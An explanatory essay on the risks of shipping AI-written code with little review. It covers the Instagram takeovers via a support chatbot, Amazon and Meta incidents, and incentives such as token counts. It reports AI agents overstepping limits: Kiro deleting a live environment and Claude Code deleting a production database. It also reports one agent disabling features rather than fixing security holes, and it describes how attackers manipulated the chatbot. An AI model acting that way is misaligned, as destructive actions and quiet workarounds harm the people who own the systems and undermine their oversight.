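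In *The Pulse*, Orosz reports hearing of many engineers who approve a pull request without really reviewing it if the AI reviewer has no real comments. Colleagues who still review as carefully as before feel overwhelmed by low-quality submissions. Companies have responded by trying various automated reviewers. Orosz's examples include CodeRabbit and SonarQube, whose makers have both sponsored his podcast. Uber built its own system, which estimates how risky each change is and shows engineers where to look more closely. This puts Orosz's January advice into practice, but it only works if the system recognises the risky changes.

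Another possibility is to verify code without reading it. Orosz agrees that thorough testing should achieve this in theory, but asks what counts as thorough. He asks whether it would have to include fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of random or malformed input, or formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. The AI often writes the tests too, so somebody has to check that they actually test the new feature. He thinks the solutions so far "feel more like experiments".

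Some projects have already moved too fast for anyone to read all the code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the job took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. That is nearly 49,000 lines of old code a day, which would take a person 27 hours to read at two seconds a line. But such a rewrite is an unusually good case for relying on tests, because the old program already shows what the new one should do, while someone building the tennis club's first booking page has nothing to compare it with.

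In October Willison (2026) wrote about a team that was giving agents a great deal of autonomy in developing a game. He thought it was working surprisingly well, but had trouble imagining the same approach for software where mistakes matter more. Jacob, a member of the team, said Claude Fable 5 made this way of working on the game possible. The team also asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to fix the problems found in a security review, and everything stopped working. Astra had turned off the insecure features and left notes to turn them on again once they were fixed. That mistake was hard to miss, but if Astra had left the features running and fixed only some of the holes, the team might never have noticed by playing the game.

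## What goes wrong when AI code ships without enough checking

On The Pragmatic Engineer's podcast in October 2025, Osmani named two security flaws that keep turning up in vibe-coded apps: leaked API keys and cross-site scripting. An API key is a long password that one program uses to get into another, such as a database or a paid mapping service. It belongs on the server, the computer the app's owner controls. If the AI puts the key in the code that runs in each visitor's browser, the app works just as well, but anyone who knows where to look can copy the key and run up charges on the owner's account or read whatever the key unlocks.

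Cross-site scripting happens when an app displays one user's text without making sure that other users' browsers treat it as text rather than code. If the tennis club's page lets members add notes to bookings, a malicious member could enter code as a note. The browser of anyone who opened the calendar would then run that code, which could cancel that person's bookings or make new ones in their name.

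An app can also look finished while any visitor can read its whole database. In a booking app, for example, when member 212 opens the booking page, her browser requests only her own bookings from the database. But a visitor can alter that request to get member 213's bookings, or everyone's, unless the database checks who sent the request and refuses it. If nobody wrote that rule, the page looks the same because normal use never sends the altered request, so the builder won't find the hole by trying out the page.

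### The Instagram takeovers

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts, including one belonging to the Obama White House, because a support chatbot didn't check that the email address they gave matched the one on the account. Meta, which owns Instagram, had let the chatbot help people recover their accounts. Orosz quotes the engineer Siddharth Sundharam on how the attack worked. The attacker connected through a server near the victim's city, so that the location looked normal, and told the chatbot that the account had been hacked. He asked it to send a verification code to his own email address, typed the code back in, and received a link for setting a new password. According to *Green All the Way Down*, attackers took over as many as 20,225 accounts between 17 April and 31 May, and Meta didn't notice for six weeks.

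Engineers at Meta told Orosz that they blamed the takeovers on AI-generated code that only another AI had reviewed, and on cuts to the security teams. Instagram's trust and safety team had lost about half its people to layoffs and compulsory work on training AI. The engineers' account is the strongest evidence in his reporting that unread AI code did serious harm, but it comes from unnamed sources, and he writes only that the change behind the takeovers "looked like one of these" unread changes. In its notice to the attorney general of Maine, Meta blamed a bug in a separate code path, which either a person or an AI could have introduced.

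The takeovers began on 17 April. Orosz says the compulsory reassignments began in late April and that Meta had set the layoffs for 20 May, so the staff losses can't explain how the flaw got in, though they may well explain why nobody noticed it for so long.

Willison (2026), in *1st June 2026*, objected to Meta's decision to connect its support system to a chatbot that could skip through the whole account recovery process. That design was dangerous whoever wrote the code. A careful reviewer might have caught the missing check, but somebody should have objected to the design before anyone wrote the code.

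### How much worse is AI-written code?

Two companies have tried to measure the difference between code written with and without AI, as Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*. The security firm Apiiro found that developers who used AI introduced roughly ten times as many security issues as those who didn't. CodeRabbit examined 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many issues of all kinds in AI-written code as in human-written code. Both companies sell protection against such problems.

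Apiiro's figure appears to measure issues per developer, and developers who use AI also write more code. In *Slow down to speed up*, Orosz cites Cursor data showing that its average user added 8,600 lines in mid-2026, up from 3,500 in January 2025. If AI users write two and a half times as much code as other developers, ten times as many issues means four times as many per line. That would still be bad, and well above CodeRabbit's ratio, so both figures could describe AI-written code in general only if security is much worse affected than everything else.

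### Code that somebody has to maintain

The founders who spent up to 30 days on a two-day job at least discovered the problem before release. Other problems appear later. Programs normally rely on libraries, packages of ready-made code that many projects share. Osmani told The Pragmatic Engineer that some people now ask whether they still need libraries when AI can write them a smaller version. But when somebody finds a security hole in a library, its maintainers can fix it once and every project that uses the library can install the fix. A team with its own generated version has to find and fix the hole itself. If the tennis club's page has its own time-zone code, someone at the club has to update it whenever a government changes its time-zone rules.

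Orosz considered this an ordinary trade-off, since libraries have security problems too. It reminded him of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. When he needed to check that an email address was valid, he used to paste in the top-rated answer without studying it. This mostly worked, but some popular answers were insecure or missed edge cases. He expected the same with AI on a larger scale, when somebody traces a bug back to a big generated pull request that a colleague had approved without checking it carefully.

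By March 2026, people who build AI tools were complaining as well. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, reports a note that Dax Raad wrote to his team at OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Raad has good reason to promote coding agents because he makes one, but he warned that they were lowering the bar for what the team released, discouraging refactoring, and not making the team any faster.

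The effect on refactoring is the least obvious of these. One likely reason is that a programmer working in untidy code by hand loses time to it every day and eventually cleans it up. An agent can usually get the next feature working anyway, so nobody notices the problem until the code is so tangled that the agent fails too.

Raad discussed his note on The Pragmatic Engineer episode *Building OpenCode with Dax Raad*. According to *Link* (2026), a listener's notes on the episode, OpenCode owes much of its popularity to being the open-source coding agent, rather than to speed. The team took that position after noticing that no coding agent had established itself as the open-source choice.

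Orosz reports a similar complaint from the chief technology officer of Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, and from several founders. They found that AI makes it easier to start a project but produces bloated code that slows the work later. Orosz adds that some studies have found a brief gain in speed followed by a large increase in technical debt, the future work that a team creates by shipping code that is hard to change.

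Experienced engineers seem to do much of the repair work. Nolan cites a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of juniors. Nolan suggests that juniors don't yet see the debt they are creating, though AI may also help them more. A survey of people's impressions can't show which explanation is right. An engineer in London told Nolan that his company had given work to cheaper staff using AI, and that a much better-paid engineer had to fix the results when they broke.

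The amount of extra code to maintain is also uncertain. In *Slow down to speed up*, Orosz cites figures from Linear, a project-tracking company, that teams with agents open five times as many pull requests as two years ago. According to Cursor's data, pull requests are three times as large as 18 months ago, and users produce 2.5 times as much code. If Cursor's figures are right, its users open slightly fewer pull requests than before. The two companies have different customers and may count differently, so their figures can't be multiplied to conclude that reviewers face 15 times as much code.

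### The text box that lost its text

Orosz's March article began with a bug on Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot. The page showed its text box before it had finished loading, and Orosz would start typing. About a second later, the page loaded his subscription details and reset the box, erasing what he had typed. In a video, he types "How can I" and loses the first two words. He says the bug affected every paying customer on every visit.

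Anyone who opened the page and waited a moment before typing would have missed the bug, which may be how it got past Anthropic's staff. Orosz complained on social media, a product manager confirmed it, and the bug was gone three days later. The box now takes slightly longer to appear but loads only once.

About 80% of Anthropic's code came from Claude Code at the time, and Orosz assumed that this included much of the website. That is plausible, but it doesn't show who wrote the text box or whether anyone reviewed it. The bug is also easier to find by using the page than by reading a diff, because each part of the code makes sense by itself and the problem comes from the order in which the parts finish. It seems that nobody at Anthropic tested the box by typing quickly and reported what happened.

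Orosz conceded Anthropic's priorities might be good business. Anthropic had built Claude Cowork, an AI tool for office documents, in ten days. Microsoft responded as fast as it could, but took two to three months to launch its own version. A company that far ahead can release something a little rough and fix it before competitors release their versions. He thought Amazon had less freedom to do this because its cloud customers pay for reliability.

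### Amazon's outages

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. One lasted six hours, during which shoppers couldn't check out, see their account details or look up prices. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note that had been prepared for a meeting about the outages and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents going back months. The newspaper also saw a later version with the reference to AI deleted. Its report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, says that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

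Amazon disputed most of this in public. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer had followed bad advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also told Fortune (2026) that junior engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Orosz's article, published several days later, presents the approval rule as fact and doesn't mention the denial.

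The two accounts of the cause differ less than they seem to. An engineer who changes a system on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if he typed it all himself. A colleague reviewing his change would have caught the mistake only if they knew the wiki was wrong. Amazon had also laid off about 30,000 corporate employees since October, which could have made outages more frequent or harder to fix.

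The stronger case against an agent comes from Amazon's cloud business, where in December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a tool that customers use to calculate their costs. Kiro deleted the whole environment the tool ran in so that it could rebuild it, and the tool was down for 13 hours. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, the company blamed wrongly set permissions and said the same thing could happen with any tool.

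Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, had a similar problem while using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on his new laptop, the agent treated the live system as duplicates it could safely remove. Nolan reports that the agent deleted the network, the services and a database holding years of course data. Amazon's support staff helped him recover the data. He blamed himself for letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes, which had removed the safety checks.

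Code review would probably not have prevented either deletion, because both agents acted directly on a live system instead of proposing a change for somebody to merge. Stricter limits on what an agent may delete would have helped. Claude Code, for instance, has settings that make it ask for permission first, but some programmers turn them off to save time.

Orosz holds the engineer responsible in such cases. If he deletes two lines of code and the server crashes, he argues, nobody blames the text editor. The comparison holds for responsibility, but an agent's actions are harder to foresee than an editor's. An editor deletes the lines its user selects, whereas nobody had told Kiro to delete the environment. Orosz partly allows for this, saying that agents can do damage that engineers don't expect until it has happened to them, and that companies like Amazon push their staff to use agents as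 much as possible.

### What companies reward

A manager told Orosz that performance reviews at Meta now include each engineer's use of tokens, the fragments of text AI companies use to measure usage. A low token count makes an engineer whose work seems to have little impact look even worse. Orosz later reported that engineers began using AI just to raise their counts after Meta announced layoffs. Employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, which would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta presumably paid much less. He describes a company where engineers might lose their jobs for writing code by hand but could keep them after causing an outage through careless review.

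Uber's most frequent AI users, who work with agents on at least 20 days a month, open 52% more pull requests than colleagues who use AI less. Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive, said that heavy use was changing engineers' productivity in a way he had never seen, and that in five years he might buy more agents instead of hiring. Orosz objects that the number of pull requests doesn't measure their quality or their value to the business. The figure also doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because the engineers who took up agents most eagerly may already have been the most productive.

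These incentives explain unchecked code better than laziness does. Reviewing a colleague's change takes time and adds nothing to the reviewer's token count, which he could raise by having an agent write another change.

### Outages without AI code

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. That figure alone doesn't show that AI code is less reliable than human code, which has also caused outages at most organisations that write a lot of software. Once AI writes much of the code, AI-written code will cause many of the outages even if it is no worse than the code it replaced.

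Several large outages in November 2026 show how easily people could blame AI for failures it didn't cause. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) lists seven organisations that had major failures in five days, including the Federal Aviation Administration, which stopped departures across the US for more than four hours. Microsoft's email service failed on the same day, but the company said that AI agents weren't involved. It traced the failure to a fix released in July, which contained a bug that made servers lock up under a particular kind of load. The bug had been in production for over three months. Woodruff believes Microsoft and finds its explanation more worrying than if AI had been the cause. If such bugs get through the old process of writing, reviewing and testing code, he argues, a company that weakens that process should expect more of them.

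AI can also contribute to an outage without writing any faulty code. In the spring, Orosz reported in *The Pulse* that the load from AI was breaking GitHub, and asked why its competitors weren't having the same trouble. Reviewing the code that agents wrote would not have reduced the amount of work they sent to GitHub.

### Slowing down

Some companies have concluded that bugs no longer matter much because agents can fix them quickly. Mitchell Hashimoto, the founder of the infrastructure company HashiCorp, calls this "AI psychosis" in a post that Orosz quotes. Hashimoto remembers the same argument from the move to cloud computing, when engineers debated whether a system should fail rarely or recover fast. They learned that fast recovery is valuable but can't turn a fragile system into a reliable one. He warns that bug reports may fall while hidden risk grows and fewer people understand the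 whole system.

Whether fast recovery is enough depends on the damage. Anthropic fixed its text box in three days, and its customers had lost a few words. Meta also fixed its flaw, but strangers had already gotten into thousands of accounts.

In March, Orosz listed several remedies. He thought engineers with a strong sense of software architecture would become more important than ever. He also mentioned formal methods, which prove code correct, and perhaps a return to older ideas from quality assurance, the work of testing software before release. Formal methods would suit a rule such as "only the owner can change an account's email address", if someone wrote the rule down. A tester whose job was to use Claude.ai like a customer would probably have found the text box bug quickly.

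All of this takes time. In June, Orosz wrote that there was a rational fix for the flood of code, but he doubted that companies were acting rationally. He called his keynote on the subject "Slow down to speed up". Engineers can't easily slow down on their own when their employer counts tokens and pull requests, so the decision is mostly up to the people who set those measures.
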